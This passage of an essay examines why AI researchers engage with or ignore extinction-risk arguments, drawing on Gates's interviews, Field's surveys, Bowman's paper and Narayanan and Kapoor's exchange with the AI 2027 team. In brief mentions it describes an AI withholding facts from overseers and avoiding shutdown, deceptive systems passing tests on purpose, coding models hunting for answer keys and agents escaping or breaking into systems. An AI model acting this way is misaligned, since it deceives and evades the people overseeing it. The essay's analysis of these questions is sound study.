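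There seems to be no documented case of a bill against a present harm, such as discriminatory hiring software, failing because lawmakers had spent their time on extinction. The events that Swoboda and colleagues describe suggest the opposite. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came after months of talk about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

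California's legislature spent a great deal of effort on a bill that never became law, but it also passed the deepfake bills in the same session. To show that this effort was a distraction, a defender of the claim would need to name another bill that the legislature would otherwise have passed.

Present harms and extinction risk do not always need separate laws either. Bristow and colleagues note that the communities concerned with each support many of the same policy proposals. Häggström regards them as natural allies against people who want AI companies to race ahead with little regulation. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures address only one kind of risk. Removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

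### What would follow if the claim were true

If every hour spent on extinction took an hour from present harms, that would be a reason to divide attention carefully, and it could justify one researcher's decision to spend the year on biased medical software. But it would not be evidence against the extinction argument. News of an approaching asteroid would take airtime from other stories whether or not astronomers had calculated its path correctly.

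Calling extinction talk a "distraction" also claims more than evidence about trade-offs can support. A fire alarm interrupts a lecture, but people call it a distraction only if they think there is no fire. Häggström therefore considers whether the risk is real a more crucial question than who gets the attention. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging organisation Signal, who dismissed extinction as a "ghost story". He says there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if she is right, but efforts to silence the subject are misguided if she is wrong. So most people who call extinction talk a distraction have already judged the extinction argument to be weak, and they should tell readers why. Lazar and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing from urgency instead.

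Häggström also infers too much from the silence of AI ethicists who dismiss the risk. He observes that they rarely explain what is wrong with the extinction argument, and concludes that they probably lack strong objections. He then offers psychological explanations, such as that speakers who habitually open talks with a joke about the Terminator films come to believe the subject is silly. But someone who sincerely believes that extinction talk harms people would avoid it even if they had an excellent rebuttal, so their silence is weak evidence about the quality of their objections.

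Not engaging may still be a poor strategy. If attention is a fixed pool, a rebuttal that persuaded people would free attention for present harms, so those who believe most firmly in a fixed pool have the most to gain from one. If each view of Coxon's post took ten seconds, its 150 million views took about 417,000 hours. A researcher who spent 320 hours, or two months of full-time work, on a rebuttal would recover that time by preventing one-thousandth of the views of a single similar post. An hour of scrolling is worth less than an hour of research, and not all of the time saved would go to reading about biased software, but the gap between 320 and 417,000 hours is wide enough to allow for both.

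The calculation fails if a rebuttal persuades nobody or prolongs the dispute. A long reply that draws many more might do both, so the distraction claim is a better reason to keep a reply short than to not reply at all. Marcus, for example, complained about the attention and said which step of the extinction argument he rejects in a single post.

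## Interviews with researchers who found the literature unfamiliar or costly to enter

Before writing even a short reply, a critic has to find out what the extinction argument is. An argument's entry cost is the time and effort an outsider needs to learn the terms, find the texts and reach the argument's strongest version. It is part of C in the rule for when scrutiny is worthwhile, so a high entry cost can justify ignoring even a fairly probable argument. The best evidence about entry cost comes from interviews and anonymous surveys, where researchers can admit that they have not read something.

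### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI. According to *Interviews* (2022), 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five came through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with an estimated median age of 30, and 87 were men.

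Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Programmers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and this might still be hard with much more capable systems. The researchers then said what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

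In the next part of the story, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. The humans who must approve its work want a one-page memo, so it leaves out some of the facts. Gates then asked the researchers whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited, and whether this is dangerous. These two claims are close to the second and third steps of the extinction argument, and the researchers could discuss them without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Gates did not ask about the final step, so researchers who agreed with both claims did not necessarily expect extinction.

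| Claim | Called it valid at some point | Responded but never called it valid | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will not do what designers intended | 55 | 40 | 58 |
| Systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown | 55 | 36 | 51 |

The count of 55 in each row overstates how convinced the sample was, because the analysis counts people who called a claim both valid and invalid as accepting it. Of the 58 people who called the first claim invalid, at most 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 said both in a single conversation. That leaves at most 37 who accepted the claim consistently. For the second claim, at least 15 people said both. Many of these researchers seem to have been making up their minds as they talked.

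In the sample, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of those who had not heard of alignment (roughly 53 per cent) still called the first claim valid, compared with about 64 per cent of those who had. Once someone had explained the problem in ordinary words, already knowing the term made little difference, and a gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small.

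Researchers who rejected the claims usually gave reasons. Some thought that ordinary development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others thought that designers would not write such an objective, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that people have alignment problems too and society copes. The most common replies to the claim about shutdown were that nobody would design a system that way and that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse.

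Such replies begin a detailed rebuttal, and a researcher can give them without having read the literature. An outsider will find it harder to learn whether somebody has already answered the objection. Advocates of the extinction argument have written a great deal about why designers might fail to write a safe objective even if they try, and a critic who doesn't know this will probably repeat a point that those advocates consider settled.

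Gates also asked some researchers whether they would work on AI alignment, and 55 answered. Three already did. Thirteen were conditionally interested, and almost all of them would need to learn more or have a more specific research question or some incentive. Thirty said no at some point. They had other priorities and skills and did not see the problem as theirs, or they felt too far from the forefront of research to be useful. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first.

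These are reasons for not doing alignment research, which is a much bigger commitment than answering an argument. Most of them would still hold if the extinction argument were sound, since a specialist in medical imaging has no more duty to work on alignment than on malaria. The request for examples, however, bears on the argument itself, and it is easier to meet now than in 2022. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the coding models that searched for answer keys are current examples of systems doing things their developers did not intend.

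On 29 July 2022, 86 of the interviewees were asked by email whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15 per cent) a new action. That is a lot for a single conversation with a stranger, but they were not asked which way their beliefs had moved. Some may have become more doubtful, or simply more interested in the subject. People who had called the first claim valid were less likely to report a lasting effect (45 per cent) than everyone else (about 60 per cent). None of the thirteen people who had expressed an interest in alignment research reported doing anything new.

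The study has other weaknesses. Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when interviewees thought advanced AI would never arrive or had rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration, so the 13 out of 55 overstates interest in the whole sample. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, without blinding, and Gates did not check all of it. Interviewees may also have been polite to Gates, who supports work on AI safety and plainly cared about the subject.

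### Misunderstandings on both sides

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding the research. Most of the 118 who answered thought that misunderstandings played a large part. Grace (2017) sorted the 74 written explanations into categories and concluded that the first three expressed basically the same view: AI does well on a few carefully specified tasks but often fails on slight variations of them, and nobody knows how to make it general, so human-level AI is extremely far away.

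In response, Grace tentatively moved her own expectations further into the future, writing that it would be "truly shocking" if she were right and machine learning researchers wrong about the state of the art. She also suspected that the researchers had misdiagnosed the disagreement. Many of them assumed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so when they met someone who was worried, they inferred that the person expected dangerous AI soon. The two might have agreed about when it would arrive and disagreed only about how early to prepare.

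The question was also too broad to show which concerns the researchers were rejecting. Grace admitted that "people's concerns" covers both a professor's argument about badly specified goals and a newspaper story about killer sex robots. A researcher who knows only the newspaper story can truthfully say that the concern is based on a misunderstanding, and may never learn of the professor's argument.

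The researchers' technical arguments are weaker now than when they made them. In Grace's paraphrase, one of their points was that an AI able to live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious. No AI does that today, but general chatbots handle a huge range of tasks that nobody specified in advance. Anyone who rejected the extinction argument in 2017 because AI was narrow, and hasn't looked at it since, needs a new reason to reject it.

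### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

Field's survey of 111 experts also measured how unfamiliarity relates to scepticism. Most of the 1,090 people invited had written NeurIPS papers. Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this misdescribes the figure. According to the results section, 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only its name, and the remaining 16 per cent presumably knew a little about it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher by an unknown amount because some of the 63 per cent recognised the name.

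The answers to the nine statements fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tended to want more powerful AI sooner. Other respondents saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

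Those with the tool view knew less about AI safety. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises, but a link this weak leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

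The link between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI does not show that reading makes people worried. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and sceptics have little reason to learn the vocabulary of a field they think is mistaken. Friends or colleagues could also introduce someone to the terms and the worry together.

A few specialists could produce much of the correlation by themselves. About 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on a five-point scale. Suppose that they scored 2 points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity and concern were completely unrelated within each group. Taking the standard deviations as 1.3 for familiarity (a guess that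 fits the published percentages) and 1.19 for the statement, the correlation across the whole sample would be

−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

That accounts for most of the −0.23 correlation. Some of the safety researchers may have joined the field because of something they read, so the calculation does not rule out an effect of reading, but it does show that the correlation is weak evidence about ordinary machine learning researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are also all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

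Only one part of the survey could have shown whether reading causes concern. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and had them rate the statements again afterwards. One reading, by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained the alignment problem. Another was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned about other technologies, and the last was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the changes were similar whichever text people had read. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature.

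*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports a similar pattern in AI Impacts' data. Researchers who had thought extensively about high-level machine intelligence were more sympathetic to alignment research, but so were those with five years' experience or less and those who had attended university in North America. This suggests that age and surroundings matter as well as arguments.

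The safety researchers in Field's survey, in turn, knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, especially about harder topics such as Markov random fields, which represent how many variables depend on one another. This would be equally weak evidence for a sceptic who argued that concern comes from not knowing how real systems work, because nobody needs Markov random fields to judge whether an AI would resist shutdown. Several terms from AI safety are also unnecessary for such judgements. For example, 77 per cent of respondents did not know "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, but people can state and attack the extinction argument without it.

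### What an outsider has to get through

Much of the early argument for AI extinction risk appeared outside academic journals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, set out his ideas in long sequences of blog posts, and some of today's prominent safety researchers also credit his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosts posts about transhumanism and eugenics. A computer scientist who finds the site through a search engine has to work out which posts are serious, which are out of date, and which of the invented terms matter.

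Peer review would normally do some of the work of sorting this literature, but safety researchers often skip it because even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had heard other reasons from researchers outside universities for not publishing in machine learning venues. They said that they did not know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, or that "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer also reports that researchers who study language technology complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the main academic venues and reinvent existing methods.

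Replying to the literature can be harder than reading it. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits members who have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A critic can publish a rebuttal elsewhere, but has to spend months in the community to publish it where many of the best-informed defenders of the extinction arguments talk to each other.

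*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts to find out which views in AI safety are consensus and which are fringe. The researcher chose interviews because many of the ideas exist "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations", so reading alone would not have been enough.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton describe how the AI safety community sustains itself. Its members share moral convictions as well as methods, and they produce and pass on knowledge through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate its claims. That would make the literature even harder to enter, since a critic would have to study the people as well as the texts. Understanding the culture helps in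 deciding how much to trust the community's forecasts, but it is less necessary for judging an argument with numbered premises, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote it.

Academic writing also takes effort to get into. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed's paper to LessWrong, a reader complained about the large blocks of text and could not find the main point.

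Advocates of the extinction argument have disagreed about whether anyone has made the case clearly. In June 2022 the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg started a discussion on Twitter about whether companies were recklessly building advanced AI while aware of the risks. Michael Page replied that they were not aware, because nobody had laid out the case very clearly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed, saying there was a "giant, almost overwhelming pile of intro resources", any one of which was more than sufficient. He still thought that a much better introduction was possible and that many people had not heard the argument in any detail.

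Both could be right, because a field can have many introductions without having one agreed statement of its argument. For a critic, that can be worse than a single text. Advocates may tell a critic who refutes Carlsmith's six premises that MIRI's version is stronger, and then, if the critic refutes that too, that MIRI's certainty is not typical. Each new version takes more reading, and the critic cannot know how much will be enough. Advocates could easily fix this by saying which text they most want critics to answer.

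In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns reported a small pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, in which 28 researchers rated introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical or speculative ones. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. Their least favourite was by Carlsmith, although its numbered premises make it one of the easiest versions of the argument to rebut.

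The researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's series because it was easier to agree with, rather than because of its style. One commenter on the study pointed out that the series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. The ratings also combined how much people liked a text, agreed with it and learned from it, so they do not show which text would best prepare a critic to reply to the extinction argument.

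A critic can skip most of the reading by attacking a premise that every version of the extinction argument shares, just as someone can doubt that the planets affect careers without studying astrology manuals. But the critic still has to read at least some of the literature to check that every version shares that premise.

### Bowman's conference paper

Samuel Bowman, then a professor at New York University, tried to bring AI extinction arguments to researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. When he shared a draft online, he said that a large majority of researchers at the field's main conferences seemed unaware of the arguments or of their relevance to language models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) starts with a problem these readers already cared about, which is whether papers in their field describe its results accurately.

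Bowman complains that researchers, often in reaction to hype, make language systems sound worse than they are. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool programs that answer questions about it. The score of the best program they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer program's score fell only from 89 to 69, yet papers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model scored 96 per cent.

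Bowman then connects this to risk. If researchers tell a company that its system does not understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it will stop listening when they warn that the system is biased. And if the field underrates its present systems, it will prepare badly for more powerful ones. He summarises the more speculative worries only after that, in about a page: that AI could make the organisations that own it unaccountable, that systems could learn the wrong objective, that they could seek power as a means to other goals, and that all this would be hard to spot in advance.

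The paper makes the literature easier to enter because it is short, went through peer review in the readers' own field, defines its terms and cites the source of each worry. Bowman also assesses the strength of the case, writing that none of the arguments is conclusive but that, as far as he knows, all have resisted "straightforward attempts at falsification". Ng would answer that vague arguments resist falsification too. A reader still has to follow the references to find out whether these arguments have resisted it because they are vague.

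Some readers of Bowman's draft thought that fighting hype has little to do with why researchers run down older systems. They thought researchers mainly want to make their own new method look better, or copy old descriptions carelessly. Bowman largely accepted this and said his framing had been a little too charitable. The criticism doesn't affect his point about risk, because an underestimate does the same damage whatever caused it.

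Bowman also tells sceptics that if the concerns about advanced AI are unfounded, correcting them would be "quite valuable", since it could redirect the money spent on them and head off harmful regulation. He notes that one foundation alone had spent over $200 million on risks from advanced AI, and that there had been little contact between the people doing this work and researchers in language processing. He argues that researchers in his field were well placed to correct the concerns, because the worries increasingly centred on the systems they built. In Gates and Burns's pilot study, Bowman's paper was among the three best-liked texts.

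### How far the reason still holds

The difficulty of entering the field was a fair reason for not engaging in 2015 and a reasonable one in early 2022, but it is much weaker now. According to Transformer, Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe", whereas the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Over 300 researchers attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) just before NeurIPS, so sceptics already travelling to the conference could have debated the arguments with many of them.

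The newest interviews suggest that awareness has grown most inside AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that does AI research and so might speed up its own improvement. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in universities. Twenty counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

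These numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 they interviewed, they found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and reached ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be included. Self-improving AI is also a different subject from extinction, though it is one way systems might become capable enough for the extinction argument's first step.

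The sceptics in this group do not sound like people shut out of a literature. They pointed to limits on computing power and data, and 15 participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which many expected to be harder for AI. In less than an hour's conversation, one PhD student raised the specific objection that language models learn what is typical in their data, while the research ideas that matter are exceptional. ICML, one of the two conferences from which Gates drew most of the 2022 sample, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme, so such objections now have an academic venue.

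A busy researcher can take a first look at the extinction argument in about an afternoon. Bowman's summary takes minutes to read, and Gates's interviews covered two of the main premises in less than an hour. The time needed to learn the whole literature is still a good reason for not judging all of it or becoming an expert in it, but it is not evidence against the argument.

Unfamiliarity with the literature affects how much weight a researcher's opinion deserves. Someone who says "I haven't read enough to answer this" has given an honest reason for declining, and listeners should not count that person as evidence for either side. But a researcher who says "I haven't read it, and it's nonsense" is relying on a general impression. That impression might come from a film, or it might come from long experience of how AI systems fail, which is worth something. Listeners cannot tell which unless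 the researcher names the premise that seems wrong.

Professional risk may now deter some academics more than the amount of reading. One participant told Field and colleagues that people who raise extinction scenarios at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Participants at AI companies, however, said their leaders encourage these discussions. A shorter introduction to the literature would not help a PhD student who already knows the argument but worries about a supervisor's reaction.

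## Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of a rival account over a point-by-point reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are familiar with the arguments for extinction risk. They have debated several people who expect superintelligence, and in 2023 Narayanan, Lazar and Howard argued that extinction was not an urgent priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, includes a note to readers. In it they write that they are "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and that the literature on superintelligence is copious. They did not attempt a point-by-point response to "potential counter arguments" because that "would make the paper several times longer".

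A point-by-point reply would be long, which is a fair reason to publish something shorter first but not evidence against the extinction argument. Narayanan and Kapoor promised follow-ups and have written them.

### The rival account

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on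 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people get power from their tools. They therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

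Finally, they think organisations can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Engineers can audit a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to what its task requires. Companies will want to do this because unreliable AI is bad for business, and regulation can help where that incentive is too weak.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account contradicts two steps of the extinction argument. The first step is that people build systems that act in the world better than humans do. If people with AI tools can match any AI system, that step is false in the sense that matters. If adoption is slow and institutions keep control, people have time to correct a faulty system, which contradicts the fourth step. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about the second step, which concerns unintended goals.

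Narayanan and Kapoor also answer two versions of the argument by name, so they only partly decline to engage. One is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips, takes the order literally and uses up everything people need to live. They reply that a system this literal-minded would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. This reply works well against a stupid machine, but not against the system MIRI fears, which would pass every early test on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to catch it. Their case against extinction depends much more on this short passage about deception than on their reply to the paperclip maximiser.

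### Why they won't argue from probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected one form of engagement in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability of extinction in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the risk from a model, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38 per cent.

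They also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

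That goes too far, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out. Write ε for the 1 per cent floor. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the better forecaster's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is then roughly

2.7 × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11 / ε² ≈ 110,000

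where 2.7 comes from the demand for 95 per cent confidence. Nobody answers that many questions, but about 1,100 would be enough if every one concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. So the habit is detectable in principle. Their other objection survives this, since skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify restrictions, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is defensible for lawmakers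 (Price would reverse it), but it gives researchers no reason to ignore the extinction argument.

Other critics defended probability estimates. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued that they let people track who has been right about AI. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal pointed out that a trend line drawn from deaths caused by today's AI would probably give a very low risk and reveal little about future systems. Sceptics' tiny probabilities therefore have the same problem as other people's large ones.

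In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would settle little. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. The middle half of Metaculus estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. It also notes that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a Covid pandemic because the case for one rested on unproven assumptions. The distinction between speculative and other risks seems to be one of degree, and a government that waits for speculative risks to become certain may have no time left to act.

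### The effort of refuting many versions

Anyone can sketch a new route to extinction in a few minutes. In one scenario raised in the 2022 tournament, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kills everyone. A careful refutation would have to cover climate engineering, the energy needed, and whether people would notice and stop it, and in that time somebody could propose several more routes.

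Refuting them one at a time also achieves little. Suppose there are n independent routes, each with probability r, and all of them require a shared condition with probability q. The chance that at least one succeeds is

P = q × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

If ten routes each have a 5 per cent chance and q is 1, the total is about 40 per cent. Completely refuting one route lowers it to 37 per cent, while halving q lowers it to 20 per cent. The argument survives the loss of one route because nine real routes would remain, not because its defenders are using a trick. But the small drop favours Ng's approach of disputing a step that every route needs.

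The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's choice to offer a rival account is that nearly every route to extinction requires an AI system to turn its abilities into a great deal of power. Most of their essay is about why that is hard, and they could not have made the same case by working through other people's scenarios.

People who argue that AI poses an extinction risk have also put effort into engaging with the other side. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski at length, even though a talk is much quicker to give than to rebut. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace looked for holes in her own side's case and admitted that any of them might have been filled in "countless writings" she had not read. A rival worldview also takes a lot of work to refute. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*,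 a long 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, oliviahelens goes through the flaws she considers most important. She wrote in the comments on the LessWrong copy that a book could be written about all the counterarguments.

### Did they avoid the strongest premise?

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves itself rapidly and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group's mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which Scott Alexander helped write, answers six of their claims in turn. The group's main complaint is that the essay treats this self-improvement loop as "something of a sideshow" when it is the key disagreement.

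The complaint is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that their argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily, because the benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use. That denies an inference, though briefly. They expanded on it in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), arguing that a system cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote they concede that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. But if self-improvement would make them less confident, it matters more to their view than they acknowledge, and they should have given it more space.

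The AI Futures Project objects more persuasively that hospitals are slow to adopt AI, but its scenario depends on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. This is a serious gap in an answer to the extinction argument, since weapons are among the most obvious ways for an AI system to kill people.

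The escape of OpenAI's agents offers some support to both sides. Slow adoption gave no protection, because no customer had adopted anything yet. But ordinary monitoring worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped.

Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to predict what comes after the world they describe, writing only "We do not know." So even if they are right about the coming decades, the extinction argument could still be right about a later period.

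### Finding the disagreement

After the AI Futures Project's reply, Narayanan and Kapoor again refused to respond point by point, but for a different reason. They wrote in the guide that Alexander had mostly talked past them and that they would probably talk past him too. Their best example concerns the limits of human ability. Alexander had argued that evolution on the savannah gave people no reason to reach the highest possible skill at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had been talking about people with modern tools and training, and had included a section explaining that human ability is not fixed by biology.

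The two sides disagree even about how much doctors use AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point in a year. A better survey might settle the question, which a longer exchange of essays would not have done.

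Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations, and one series of them led to a joint statement. In July 2025 Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini then drafted the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published on 12 November.

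Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team list eleven points of agreement. Both teams think that AI alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways tests miss, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems. They also agree that the world will not be normal at all if "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, arrives within a decade. They disagree about whether that can happen. The AI 2027 team expects companies to build such AI by automating research, with median dates between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn through long contact with the real world, which would slow it down.

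Kapoor and colleagues thus turned a dispute between worldviews into a question that evidence can help answer. A point-by-point reply alone would probably not have done this, since the first one went badly on the subject of human ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain their view of self-improvement in response to that reply, and the joint statement quotes their explanation. The rival account was a good start, but it also needed an opponent willing to examine it claim by claim.

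Both teams had predicted that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but evidence against this has since emerged. On 22 May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They had many doubts about the claim, including that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, but they granted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working with little or no help for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

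A day earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's economic effects but not of its dangers. They replied that their two views rest on different arguments, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. They rely on defences spread across society to counter misuse, and think government limits on what companies can release would be costlier and less effective.

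The point about attackers applies equally to an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Slow diffusion, the part of the essay that has persuaded the most people, therefore does little to answer the extinction argument. The answer has to rely on control, which the two teams still disagree about. According to their joint statement, the AI 2027 team expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. None of the statement's eleven points is about extinction.

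## Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio on motives for warning and for silence

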